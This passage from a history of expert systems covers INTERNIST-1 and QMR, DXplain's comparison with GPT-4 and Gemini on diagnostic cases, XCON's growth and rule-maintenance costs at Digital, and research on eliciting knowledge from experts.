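By 1982 the knowledge base had more than 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 findings. It also had about 2,600 links between diseases, such as one disease causing another, and about 6,500 relations between findings, such as the fact that only women have irregular periods. Miller and colleagues estimated the work at 15 person-years. By 2010, according to Miller, building and maintaining it had taken about 50.

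Most of this time went into reading rather than interviews. Myers had a photographic memory and a reputation as the Sherlock Holmes of American diagnosis, but he based the profiles on the published literature instead of his own recollection. A finding could enter a profile only if two separate groups of doctors had reported seeing it in their own patients. The contributor, often a senior medical student working as a volunteer, read the textbooks and then 50 to 250 journal articles, consulted specialists about inconsistencies and drew up a profile that had 85 findings on average. Myers then led a seminar to review it. Reviewing the literature alone typically took two to four weeks of full-time work. At that rate 500 profiles would take roughly 20 to 40 person-years, so either the early profiles went faster or the 1982 figure left out some of the volunteers' time.

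The literature could supply the frequencies, because case reports and series show how many patients with a disease had a given finding. They seldom show how many patients with that finding had the disease, so the evoking strengths came mainly from Myers and other senior clinicians. Assigning these strengths became easier once about half the profiles existed, because a contributor could compare a proposed value with those for other diseases that produce the same finding.

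In the early 1990s Nunzia Giuse, a physician on the project, and her colleagues tested whether different people would write the same profile. They gave clinical experts at seven sites the same 109 articles on abscesses around the kidney, along with software that enforced the project's conventions. Miller reported that the profiles were very similar. Since everyone had the same articles, the study did not test whether the experts would have found the same evidence on their own.

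Miller and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base included 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. A year earlier, Buchanan had reported the estimate of 30 percent coverage. The two figures presumably measure different things, and both depend on a judgment of what the whole field contains. Even the higher figure can leave a seriously ill patient only partly covered, because such patients often have several diseases. If a patient has three major diagnoses, the chance that a knowledge base with 75 percent coverage includes all three is 0.75³, or about 42 percent.

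Gaps in coverage also made the program brittle. As Myers noted, if a contributor left a finding out of a disease's profile, the program counted that finding as evidence against the disease. If a disease was missing altogether, the program could only compare the others. It required a diagnosis to score well above the alternatives but set no minimum score, so it could accept a poor explanation if the others were much worse.

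### The 1982 test against physicians

For their first systematic evaluation, Miller and colleagues used case records from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In each, an invited expert, the discussant, reasons through a difficult case before hearing what the pathologists found. The team reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses, 43 in total, were all in the knowledge base. They gave the program the findings available to the discussant, then compared its diagnoses with those of the discussant and the doctors who had treated the patient.

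| | INTERNIST-1 | Treating doctors | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative (first on an unresolved list) | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses given | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program got 58 percent of the diagnoses right, against 65 percent for the treating doctors and 81 percent for the discussants. In 11 of its 18 misses, the treating doctors, the discussant or both had also missed the diagnosis. This was a strong performance across so wide a field for a program that did little more than add up points. But leaving out 23 cases favored the program, because it could not have diagnosed all the major diseases in any of them. Without those cases, the test also could not show how often the program would accept a wrong diagnosis when the right one was missing from its knowledge base. Miller and colleagues concluded that the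 program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

Its most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. Once the program had accepted a diagnosis, it attributed every finding in that disease's profile to the disease, as it attributed the jaundice to the gallstone in the invented case, and it could not reverse the decision when contrary evidence came in. The profiles also mixed causes of a disease with its effects. In one patient, the program attributed low blood potassium to a brain disorder caused by liver failure. But low potassium helps bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause for the low potassium.

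Other errors arose because the program could not reason about time, place or severity. It attributed pressure on a patient's stomach to a liver tumor when the cause was an inflamed pancreas. It could record that abdominal pain was acute or chronic, but not that the pain had started near the navel and moved to the lower right over several hours, as it does in appendicitis. It also counted related findings twice, much as MYCIN did with overlapping rules. For example, a patient with a high level of one form of bilirubin, a bile pigment, in the blood usually has it in the urine as well, but the program added points for each finding.

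Miller and colleagues proposed fixing several of these faults by inserting intermediate states, such as abnormal handling of bilirubin, between diseases and findings. Pople began work on a successor, CADUCEUS, that would reason about causes, time and severity. Myers soon became frustrated by the labor of writing knowledge for it. He said he had already given the project a person-decade and did not have a person-century left for the new version. Few published case series described how a disease developed over time or how severe it became, and there was no standard way to record either.

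### From oracle to assistant

In the mid-1980s Miller and Myers instead kept the profiles as they were and built a new program, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), that changed how doctors used the knowledge base. It ran on a personal computer.

INTERNIST-1 had worked like an oracle. A doctor translated the case into the program's exact vocabulary, typed it in and waited for a diagnosis, which typically took 60 to 90 minutes. Only people with access to a computer facility at Stanford could run it. Miller came to think it solved the wrong problem, since few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when faced with a difficult case. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that the ambitious oracle model was one reason doctors had not adopted diagnostic programs more widely.

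With QMR, doctors could ask smaller questions and get answers within seconds or minutes. They could look up the most common findings in a disease, or enter a suspected diagnosis and see which of the patient's findings it explained, which expected findings were missing and what to check next. They could also enter a few findings and get a ranked list of possible diagnoses. For a patient with a fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red blood cell count, QMR listed 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart valves ranked first.

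The doctor then had to decide which possibilities to take seriously, and the result depended on the quality of the list. *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested QMR and three other commercial programs, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel, on 105 difficult cases based on real patients. Ten expert clinicians wrote the cases and listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52 to 71 percent across the programs, but on average only 19 to 37 percent of the diagnoses a program suggested were relevant. Each program also missed more than half of the diagnoses on the experts' lists.

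However, each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but judged relevant, which is what Myers had originally wanted from a computer. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs only for physicians who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest. In an accompanying editorial, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Kassirer (1994) gave the programs a C.

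QMR went on sale in the early 1990s, but sales eventually faltered, and it was off the market by 2010. Miller suspected that buyers had received too little training. At tutorials run by the project team, doctors expected functions the program lacked and overlooked the features it did have. They became long-term users only if they had worked on problems of their own with an experienced user beside them.

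### DXplain and language models

DXplain is still in use. The Laboratory of Computer Science at Massachusetts General Hospital began developing it in 1984 and released it in 1986 with about 500 diseases. It now covers more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 findings. As in INTERNIST-1, each finding in a disease profile has a frequency and an evoking strength. According to the hospital, each disease also has one number for how common it is and another for how much harm could result from missing it. Reviewers can therefore check prevalence and harm separately, which MYCIN's certainty factors did not allow.

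Edward Hoffer, one of DXplain's designers, thought the main obstacle to wider use was that doctors do not realize when they need help. In an interview with the magazine Proto (2015), he cited a study in which doctors diagnosed about 55 percent of fairly easy cases correctly and rated their confidence at 7.2 out of 10. On hard cases they were right 6 percent of the time, but their confidence fell only to 6.4. Hoffer wanted DXplain to run in the background of electronic medical records and alert doctors who had not asked for help.

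Doctors can now also describe a patient to a general language model in ordinary prose. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with the versions of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 available in March 2024, using 36 difficult cases based on real patients. The cases were more than 20 years old but apparently unpublished, so the models were unlikely to have trained on them. The language models received the text of each case and had to list at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. DXplain needed findings in its own vocabulary, so three physicians marked the findings in each case. Two members of the DXplain team, who did not know the diagnoses, then translated the findings that at least two of the physicians had marked.

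| Correct diagnosis among the first 25 (of 36 cases) | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without laboratory results | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| With laboratory results | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |

DXplain came first in both conditions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. It also had advantages, since its knowledge base included all 36 correct diagnoses, physicians had extracted the findings for it, and its own developers ran the study. With laboratory results, DXplain put the correct diagnosis among its first five in 14 cases, GPT-4 in 13 and Gemini in 8. It is still striking that two general-purpose models, both since superseded, came close to a specialist system with four decades of work behind it.

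The systems also missed different cases. Across all versions of the cases, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis for 7 of the 12 that GPT-4 missed and 9 of the 14 that Gemini missed. Each language model did so for 4 of the 9 that DXplain missed. A doctor who consulted both kinds of system would therefore have seen the correct diagnosis more often, but would have had a longer list to go through.

More recent models do very well once they have all the evidence. In April 2026 Arya Rao and colleagues published a study of 21 language models, tested during 2025 on 29 standard cases. The models received each case in stages, and medical students scored every stage against a standard medical manual, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, said all the models reached the correct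 final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time when they had all the relevant information. They did much worse at the earlier step of drawing up a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the findings so far. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reported that they failed to give an appropriate list more than 80 percent of the time.

This failure rate does not show that DXplain is better at the early stage, because Feldman and colleagues asked only whether the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere among 25, while Rao and colleagues judged the list as a whole. The older programs had also done poorly when Berner and colleagues looked at whole lists. But Myers thought doctors most needed help at the early stage, and a high score on the final diagnosis is little evidence of how well a program performs there.

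### What an inspectable profile costs

DXplain's clearest remaining advantage is that people can trace its errors. It missed a case of cryoglobulinemia, in which blood proteins clump in the cold, partly because its profile of the disease left out an abnormal antibody. It ranked a tear in the aorta too low because the patient had been in pain for three weeks, and the profile counted a long illness too heavily against that diagnosis. An editor can correct both entries, and the corrections will apply to every later patient. A language model that misses a diagnosis has no such entry to correct. Feldman and colleagues also pointed out that a language model may give different answers to the same case or invent facts.

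A user can click on any diagnosis in DXplain to see which findings support it and which others would strengthen it. This explanation shows what the program used, but not why a disease produces a finding or why an evoking strength is 2 rather than 3. In the late 1980s, QMR's builders partly addressed this problem with an editing program that recorded the sources for each entry, how authoritative they were and how many patients had shown the finding, such as 15 out of 31. A reviewer could then check the evidence for a frequency, which no one could do for a certainty factor in MYCIN.

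Profiles need continual updating to stay correct. Miller estimated that 1 to 3 percent of the known findings for a typical disease change each year. For *Evaluation of Long-Term Maintenance of a Large Medical Knowledge Base* (1995), Dario Giuse and colleagues asked five physicians to update 15 QMR profiles. The updates changed 16 percent of the entries overall, and as many as 95 percent in one profile. Most of the changes reflected new evidence in the medical literature, and they affected laboratory findings much more than symptoms.

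Diagnostic knowledge is relatively stable. Miller estimated that the recommended treatments for a disease turn over within a few years, while the signs of an untreated disease take decades or centuries to change as much. A knowledge base of treatments as broad as INTERNIST-1's diagnostic one would have needed far more upkeep. Even for diagnosis, the Pittsburgh team made corrections almost daily, reran its textbook cases every two or three years and reviewed the literature on each disease every five to ten. Myers rewrote the profile for Legionnaires' disease from scratch in 1980, about three years after doctors first described the disease, because data from larger groups of patients had replaced the early case reports.

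Hoffer said in 2015 that he and a colleague were DXplain's medical editors, scanning more than 100 journals and turning textbook words like "often" and "seldom" into numbers. At about that size, DXplain's profiles held some 127,000 pairs of a disease and a finding. If these change as fast as Miller estimated, about 1,300 to 3,800 need revision every year.

Feldman and colleagues suggested that language models could take over some of this work. In preliminary trials, a model reliably extracted findings from a doctor's prose and translated them into DXplain's vocabulary, a task that had taken several physicians in the comparison. They also proposed asking a language model to justify the diagnoses DXplain had missed, so the editors could look for errors in the profiles. The editors would still have to check each justification against the literature before changing an entry.

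## XCON and the cost of keeping rules up to date, 1978–1990

The signs of a disease change slowly, so two editors reading journals could keep DXplain reasonably current. XCON, the best-known commercial expert system, was harder to keep up to date because its rules described computers, which their manufacturer redesigned all the time. By 1987, about half of XCON's rules were changing every year.

The Digital Equipment Corporation, one of the largest computer makers of the period, used XCON to check and complete customers' orders. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, began work on the program in December 1978 and called it R1. Digital put it into regular use in January 1980 and renamed it XCON.

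### Why computer orders suited rules

Digital let customers choose their own combinations of parts, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. In the factory, a technical editor had to check whether the parts on an order would work together and draw diagrams showing where each one went. A typical system had about 90 parts, chosen from the roughly 400 that Digital offered for its VAX-11/780 computer. About one order in five lacked something essential. Bobrow and colleagues counted three earlier attempts to automate the job with conventional programs. They said these attempts failed partly because it was hard to see how the pieces of such a program interacted and to change them as knowledge grew.

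R1 worked forward from the order, applying one rule at a time, as McDermott explained in *The Formative Years* (1981). A typical rule concerned a circuit board that connected terminals to the computer. If R1 had picked such a board and found enough free slots for it, but had not yet assigned the panel space the board also needed, the rule made R1 check the panel space next.

Configuring an order took about a thousand steps, with an average of three possible moves at each. That allows roughly 10^477 sequences, far too many to search. But a configurer who knows enough can place each part without having to move it later. McDermott had expected to write rules for detecting a bad layout and backing out of it, but found that he did not need them.

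The task was favorable in other ways too. Whether a board fits a slot is a matter of fact, while MYCIN's builders had to ask specialists how strongly a sign suggested an organism. Digital had two manuals on the task, and one of its engineers had already divided it into subtasks. The choice of the VAX was lucky. Digital's older PDP-11 line had vaguer constraints and more than ten times as many parts, and McDermott thought that Digital would probably not have adopted R1 if he had started with the PDP-11.

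### From 250 rules to 6,200

McDermott spent three person-months on the first version, whose 250 rules could configure simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. He found these cases by showing R1's layouts to Digital's experts. When they explained a mistake, they usually thought of several related rules. He wrote two subtasks as fixed procedures because the experts swore that they had told him everything about them, but they had left things out.

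In late 1979 six experts checked R1's layouts for 50 recent orders, spending about an hour on most of them. They found 12 mistakes, 10 of them in details that human configurers did not work out. Digital expected R1 to soon configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly, but the 50 test orders were too few to reveal how much knowledge was missing. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The causes divided fairly evenly among wrong rules, missing rules, wrong descriptions of parts, order-entry errors and confusion by the person filing the report. The first three were faults in R1's own knowledge, and they affected roughly a quarter of all orders.

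| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Demonstration on simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases and more kinds of parts |
| Mid-1980 | 500 | Complete rewrite at Carnegie Mellon |
| December 1980 | 850 | Corrections and new functions |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Digital's staff take over upkeep |
| 1983 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the United States |
| About 1984 | 3,500 | The PDP-11 line as well |
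| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital is writing a successor |

McDermott gave the counts up to 1980. Stephen Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, based on a talk he gave in 1983 as one of Digital's AI specialists, gives those for 1981 and 1983. Bobrow and colleagues published the figure of 3,500 in 1986, but they relied on a 1984 article by Judith Bachant and McDermott, so the figure probably dates from 1984. The last count comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

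R1 had taken less than one person-year to reach the factory, but growing it to 3,500 rules took more than 50 person-years. By the end of 1980 Digital had a group of 12 to look after it: a manager, five people for the rules, three for the descriptions of parts and three to fit the program into the company's work. Polit recalled that the group needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could maintain the rules. Digital later trained people for this work with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

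The investment paid off. By the mid-1980s XCON was configuring more than 97 percent of VAX-11 orders. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* says it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and was saving $25 million a year, while a text from the University of Auckland reports Digital's claim of about $40 million. Bobrow and colleagues heard that XCON repaid its development cost every few months, which fits the lower figure. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, 50 person-years would have cost $5 million, which savings of $25 million a year would cover in about ten weeks. The savings estimates all depend on how many mistakes and delays there would have been without XCON, which nobody could observe.

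### Rules for a task that kept changing

Bobrow and colleagues sorted about 2,500 of the added rules by purpose. Slightly under 40 percent made major refinements to the program's knowledge, and 10 percent made minor ones. About 35 percent covered new types of computer, and about 15 percent extended the task itself. About half of the growth therefore had little to do with uncovering what the original experts knew, since even a perfect interview in 1979 would not have produced rules for machines that Digital added to the task later.

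Some of the extensions came from learning how the factory worked. In July 1980 a manager complained that R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders. McDermott was shocked, since adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building R1. But when a part was missing, the factory assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so it had no use for a diagram of the completed system. Fixing this took about 50 rules, which made R1 configure each incomplete order twice, once with the missing parts and once without the parts that depended on them.

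By 1987, changing about 50 percent of XCON's rules a year meant changing roughly 3,100 rules, more than the whole program had contained in 1983. Physicians changed a smaller share, 16 percent, of the entries when they updated a sample of QMR's disease profiles. Polit thought upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Soloway and colleagues wrote that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change.

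### How rules interfere with one another

An if-then rule looks self-contained, so adding one to a large collection ought to be as easy as adding one to a small collection. In practice, what a rule does depends on which other rules could apply at the same moment. R1's engine, OPS, had to choose one of them. It relied heavily on a special-case strategy: if one rule matched all the facts that another matched and at least one more, OPS applied the more specific rule. Imagine three rules for placing circuit boards:

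1. If a board is waiting and a cabinet has a free slot, put the board in that slot.
2. If a board is waiting, a cabinet has a free slot and the cabinet's power supply is near its limit, put the board in the next cabinet.
3. If a board is waiting, a cabinet has a free slot and the cabinet holds the disk drive that the board controls, put the board in that slot.

Suppose the program starts with rules 1 and 2. When the power supply is near its limit, both apply, and OPS runs rule 2 because that rule matches one more fact. Rule 1 seems to cover every waiting board, but rule 2 creates an exception that isn't written in rule 1.

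A knowledge engineer then adds rule 3 to keep boards close to their drives. It works on the test orders, but a later order has a cabinet with the right drive and a power supply near its limit. Rules 2 and 3 both apply, and neither matches all of the other's facts, so the special-case strategy cannot decide between them. OPS falls back on other criteria, such as which facts are most recent. The choice may depend on whether an earlier rule recorded the drive or the power supply last.

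If OPS applies rule 3, the board goes into a cabinet that cannot power it. The board is no longer waiting, so rule 2 cannot apply to it. The program never moves a part once it has placed it, so the mistake stays in the layout. The knowledge engineer can repair rule 3 by adding a condition about the power supply, but only after discovering that rule 2 matters.

With 250 rules, about 31,000 pairs might conflict in this way, and with 6,200 rules, more than 19 million might. Most pairs are harmless because McDermott grouped the rules by subtask, and rules for different subtasks seldom compete. But these rules can still affect each other by changing the facts that other rules use. For example, to meet special requests from customers, his team wrote about 100 rules that altered the recorded facts so that the ordinary rules would produce a different layout. This left the ordinary rules almost unchanged,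 but someone reading one of them could no longer tell from its text when another rule had altered the facts it used.

At first, the benefits of this method were more obvious than its dangers. McDermott reported that large extensions in 1980 had required virtually no changes to existing rules, but he had also seen the rules become convoluted. His team rewrote R1 that year and eliminated about 150 rules by removing repetition, finding more general rules and simplifying the approach. He expected that it would need another rewrite. Leonardo Bottaci (1985), in a thesis at Brunel University, concluded that rules are no easier to extend than other forms of knowledge, and that the difficulty depends on how people organize them.

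### The RIME rewrite

Digital responded with RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"), a new rule language in which it began writing XCON's successor. XCON's developers had often used the conditions of a rule to control when it would run, much as MYCIN's Rule 535 had a diagnostic strategy hidden among its medical conditions. RIME required developers to separate the steps of solving a problem, such as proposing actions, choosing one and carrying it out.

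In the example, rules 2 and 3 would each propose a place for the board. A separate rule would state that a safe power supply matters more than a short distance to the drive. A maintainer could then find and dispute that priority, which would no longer depend on which fact the program had recorded last. Someone would still have to notice that the two proposals could conflict and know which to prefer.

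Soloway and colleagues could judge only whether XCON's successor might be easier to maintain, because Digital was still writing it. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, called maintaining the original XCON a "nightmare". They attributed much of the difficulty to rules whose purpose nobody had specified, and proposed that each rule name the operation it performs and leave the details to separate methods. Other researchers developed ripple-down rules, which limit each correction to the cases that an existing rule had got wrong.

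XCON's rules were readable one at a time, but the program as a whole was still not easy to check. A reviewer could agree with each of three rules for placing boards and not notice that together they could overload a cabinet.

### Choosing a task worth the trouble

Bobrow and colleagues compared XCON with projects at Xerox and the oil-services company Schlumberger to work out which tasks were worth building an expert system for. The problem had to be valuable enough to justify tens of person-years of work, and it had to last. At Xerox, they spent three months on a program for diagnosing faults in a computer's disk system, then had to put it aside for another three. When they returned, the manufacturer's new disk had a single circuit board that technicians could simply replace, which made the knowledge collected for the program obsolete.

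Bobrow and colleagues recommended tasks that take an expert an hour or two. A shorter task probably has a simpler solution, and a longer one usually draws on too much knowledge. The task should also be one that experts do routinely, so that there are plenty of test cases. They turned down a proposal for a program to design device controllers because every controller was different. They also advised against tasks that depend mainly on common sense, which they called a "tar pit".

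Relying on one expert was another risk. Schlumberger's program interpreted measurements of how rock layers tilt around an oil well. Its builders learned only late in the project that the expert behind its first knowledge base worked very differently from many of his colleagues. For Pride, a Xerox program that helped engineers design the paper path in copiers, the team first wrote more than 20 pages of design knowledge, with over 100 pages of appendices. The knowledge engineers then tried to solve new problems by following the document exactly, which exposed steps the experts took without mentioning them.

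This advice makes sense for a company, but it rules out much of the judgment that researchers had hoped to capture. The best candidates were bounded, routine tasks with a large payoff, and few companies had a task that fit as well as Digital's.

### The commercial decline

XCON's success helped start a boom. Researchers left universities to found companies, sometimes after working at other firms. In a Computer History Museum transcript (2020), a pioneer named McCune recalled that a Stanford research group moved to the company Systems Control, which he and three colleagues later left to start their own firm. Software Memories' *AI memories* names four startups that led the business: Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group. By 1984, many experienced researchers were uneasy. Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who wrote R1) opened a panel that year by worrying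 that expectations had risen too high. The discussion was published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), and the boom ended within a few years.

The collapse of the Lisp machine market around 1987 is one explanation for the decline of expert systems, though it better explains what happened to the machines' makers. Lisp machines were expensive computers built for the programming language that AI researchers preferred, and many expert systems ran on them until ordinary workstations caught up. XCON was slow after Digital moved it to a VAX, taking about 15 minutes of computing for an average order, but Digital fixed this by rewriting the engine in a faster language. Cheaper computers should have helped expert systems, but they did not reduce the number of rules that needed changing.

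Overselling hurt expert systems. According to Bobrow and colleagues, Digital almost canceled R1 three times because the term "expert system" led people to expect an instant expert and the program kept making mistakes. They also complained that vendors exaggerated the power of their tools and understated the work of building a system with them. But exaggeration disappoints buyers only if the product falls short, so it cannot fully explain their disappointment.

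Fitting a program into people's work was a more fundamental difficulty. Doctors using MYCIN had to type in results that were already on another computer, and R1 at first produced diagrams that the factory could not use. In Schlumberger's program, the user interface took up 42 percent of the memory, while the explicit knowledge and the inference engine together took up about 30 percent. A company that had bought only an engine for running rules still had most of this work to do.

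Accounts from the time most strongly support knowledge cost as the explanation. Bobrow and colleagues had seen projects stop abruptly once the excitement of a prototype wore off and somebody worked out what upkeep would cost. The problem was particularly serious in law, where legislators amend statutes at unpredictable intervals. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, wrote that maintenance problems had limited the practical use of such programs. XCON survived because it saved enough money to pay for thousands of changes a year. An equally accurate program that saved less could fail to justify the cost of maintaining it.

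Programs for configuring products remained in use after the expert systems business declined. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, by Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, describes how developers moved from rules to models. A model describes each part and what it can connect to, and a general solver works out the layout, so a new part often needs only a new description. Teknowledge used to close its presentations with a slide reading "Knowledge engineering is more than software engineering", and later added "(But not much more.)". The name "expert system" also faded. In another transcript from the Computer History Museum, a moderator asked a group of the field's pioneers whether anyone still used it, and Brad Allen replied that there were still expert systems conferences.

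## What experts can and cannot say about their own judgment, 1970–1995

Digital's experts had left gaps even in the two XCON subtasks they thought they had described completely. They may have known the missing rules and not thought of them, in which case a better question would have brought the rules out. But they may also have had the skill without ever having the rules, and then no question would have worked. Between 1970 and 1995, psychologists and knowledge engineers found good evidence that both happen.

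### Ways of questioning an expert

Most builders of expert systems relied on interviews, but Robert Hoffman, an experimental psychologist, noticed that their papers and textbooks contained almost nothing about how to conduct one efficiently. In the summer of 1983 he tried several methods of elicitation, or getting an expert to reveal knowledge, at a US Army laboratory where experts interpreted aerial photographs. Hoffman (1984), in *Methodological preliminaries to the development of an expert system*, reported that one expert looked at a photograph and said which bacterial infections people sent to the area were likely to catch, having worked this out from the climate and the pattern of ponds and vegetation.

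Hoffman's structured interview began with a list of 1,427 statements about landforms, which took about 60 hours to compile from published guides. An expert then spent ten hours reading the list aloud and correcting it. He changed or deleted 431 statements, or 30 percent, and added 209. According to the guides, for example, alluvial fans (deposits that streams leave at the foot of a slope) have no distinct gully shape, but the expert said their gullies are usually U-shaped.

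In a constrained task, the questioner withholds something the expert normally relies on. In one such task, two experts looked at a pair of photographs for one minute, without maps or any hint of the location. They described the area from memory for ten minutes, then discussed it for five more while looking at the photographs again. Both were reluctant to guess, but when Hoffman encouraged them, they produced long chains of inference about things such as the season or the yearly rainfall.

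Experts can also think aloud while they work on a hard case. Two of them studied a puzzling radar image of a coastal site that had been a naval airfield in the Second World War. A maker of weather balloons had since built over parts of it, and one of the hangars had become a furniture factory. The experts would propose an explanation, work out what else should be visible if it were true, and look for it. They settled the case only some days later, after doing background research.

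| Method | Experts | Time counted | Inferences or corrections per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a prepared list | 1 | 9 hours | 1.2 |
| Describing photographs after one minute's viewing | 2 | 15 minutes per pair of photographs | 2 to 3 |
| Thinking aloud about a hard case | 2 | 1 hour | 1.8 |

These rates are too rough to rank the methods. One expert made 15 inferences from a view of the Hudson Valley and the other made 61, a bigger difference than any between methods. The rate for the prepared list includes 146 deletions as new knowledge and leaves out 60 hours of preparation. Including those hours lowers it from about 70 an hour to 9.

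The repertory grid is a more indirect method. The psychologist George Kelly devised it in the 1950s to find out how people see the others in their lives, and John Boose of Boeing built a program in the 1980s that used it on experts. Suppose the expert is a gardener. The program names three causes of yellow leaves (overwatering, lack of nitrogen and a cold draft) and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The gardener replies that the first two take weeks to show, while the effects of a draft appear overnight. The gardener then rates every cause for speed on a scale from 1 to 5, and further comparisons produce more scales. If two causes have the same ratings on every scale, the program asks how they differ. If two scales put the causes in the same order, it asks whether one implies the other.

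A grid can bring out distinctions that an expert would never think to mention, but it does not show what the expert does first and what can wait. Tom Gruber worked on that problem in his doctoral research in the 1980s. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on his website, describes a program with which a heart surgeon worked through a patient's case and justified each decision, so that the program could learn which order of tests and treatments keeps the risk low. The program had to contain a fair amount of knowledge about diagnosis before it could ask sensible questions.

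Ian Neale reviewed the whole range of methods in *First generation expert systems* (1988) and concluded that none was best everywhere and that the choice should depend on the field, the task, the expert and the knowledge engineer. He also thought that builders tended to put too much trust in textbooks and in experts' own accounts of how they solve problems. Hoffman's expert rejected or amended almost a third of what the guides said, which is a good reason to be careful with textbooks.

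### A few rules a day

Writers on expert systems often repeated that elicitation yields two to five rules a day. Peter Jackson helped spread the figure in his textbook *Introduction to Expert Systems*, first published in 1986, but he presented it as a general estimate, not a measurement. It agrees with a 1981 passage, quoted by Hoffman, in which Richard Duda and John Gaschnig wrote that a few hundred rules could take several months of the expert's time and even more of the builder's. If that means 300 rules in four months of 21 working days, the rate is 3.6 rules a day. McDermott's first version of XCON had 250 rules and took three person-months, which is about four rules a day.

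The figure is therefore reasonable for a capable builder's first draft, but much too high for a knowledge base tested and corrected over years, such as MYCIN's, which grew by only a few rules a week.

At Hoffman's rate of two inferences a minute, an expert would produce 960 in an eight-hour day, hundreds of times the usual number of rules. Part of the gap arises because one rule may combine half a dozen of the statements he counted. He also measured only the time with the expert. Transcribing a tape took about two minutes for every minute of talk, and sorting the transcript into separate statements took another five minutes a page. After that, somebody had to turn the statements into rules, run them on cases and find out what was missing. If debugging and validation usually took as large a share of the effort as Lederberg reported for DENDRAL, a perfect interview technique would have saved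 only a small part of the total.

### Builders who found it easy

Some people in industry thought researchers had exaggerated the bottleneck. In *The Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck* (1988), Cullen and Bryman used a survey of projects to argue that it was time to reassess the idea. An editorial that year on the *problem of knowledge elicitation* called the bottleneck an "early slogan" that had motivated many researchers, and doubted whether anyone knew how widely industry was using their results.

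The most detailed account from this side is by D'Agapeyeff (1988), whose company, Expertech, sold a program for building expert systems on personal computers. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, he wrote that he could not understand where the notion of the inarticulate, easily bored expert had come from. His company had experience of some 2,000 knowledge bases, not all of them complete, and he reported that a confident, well-prompted expert would tire out any knowledge engineer. In one early experiment, 18 family doctors spent a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine conditions. By the end they could agree on draft knowledge bases, though these were far from complete.

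He thought unprompted interviews were a poor way to get rules because people recall practical knowledge in the situation where they use it. In his method, the knowledge engineer therefore drafted a few rules, ran them in front of the expert and waited for mistakes. A wrong answer often prompted the expert to state, apparently without thinking, a rule about something nobody had mentioned before. On one project, the knowledge engineer first heard of "blue widgets" late in the work.

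Some of the knowledge gathered this way was in no manual. The law simplified the formalities for estates worth less than £5,000, and a conventional program would have applied that limit exactly. An expert at a financial institution would treat an estate of £5,200 as if it were under the limit, because the safeguards were already in place. Miners who diagnosed faults in coal cutters took extreme care to keep dirt out of the control units, since opening one might mean taking the whole machine out of the mine to clean it. D'Agapeyeff suspected that an expert at head office might not fully appreciate this.

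D'Agapeyeff admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he was selling the tool. But his account is compatible with the researchers' complaints, because his clients could choose their problems. He wrote that elicitation may be simple, difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. When the knowledge turned out to be too intangible, a business could usually change the scope of the project, which doctors treating meningitis cannot do. He also acknowledged that even when rules "pour out", getting them complete enough for use is a separate and substantial undertaking.

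### When people's reports are wrong

Prompting can recover what an expert has forgotten to mention, but what the expert says may still be false. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the best-known evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly all denied it.

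Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier had published in 1931. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually put a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them said the moving cord had helped. One participant, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging through trees.

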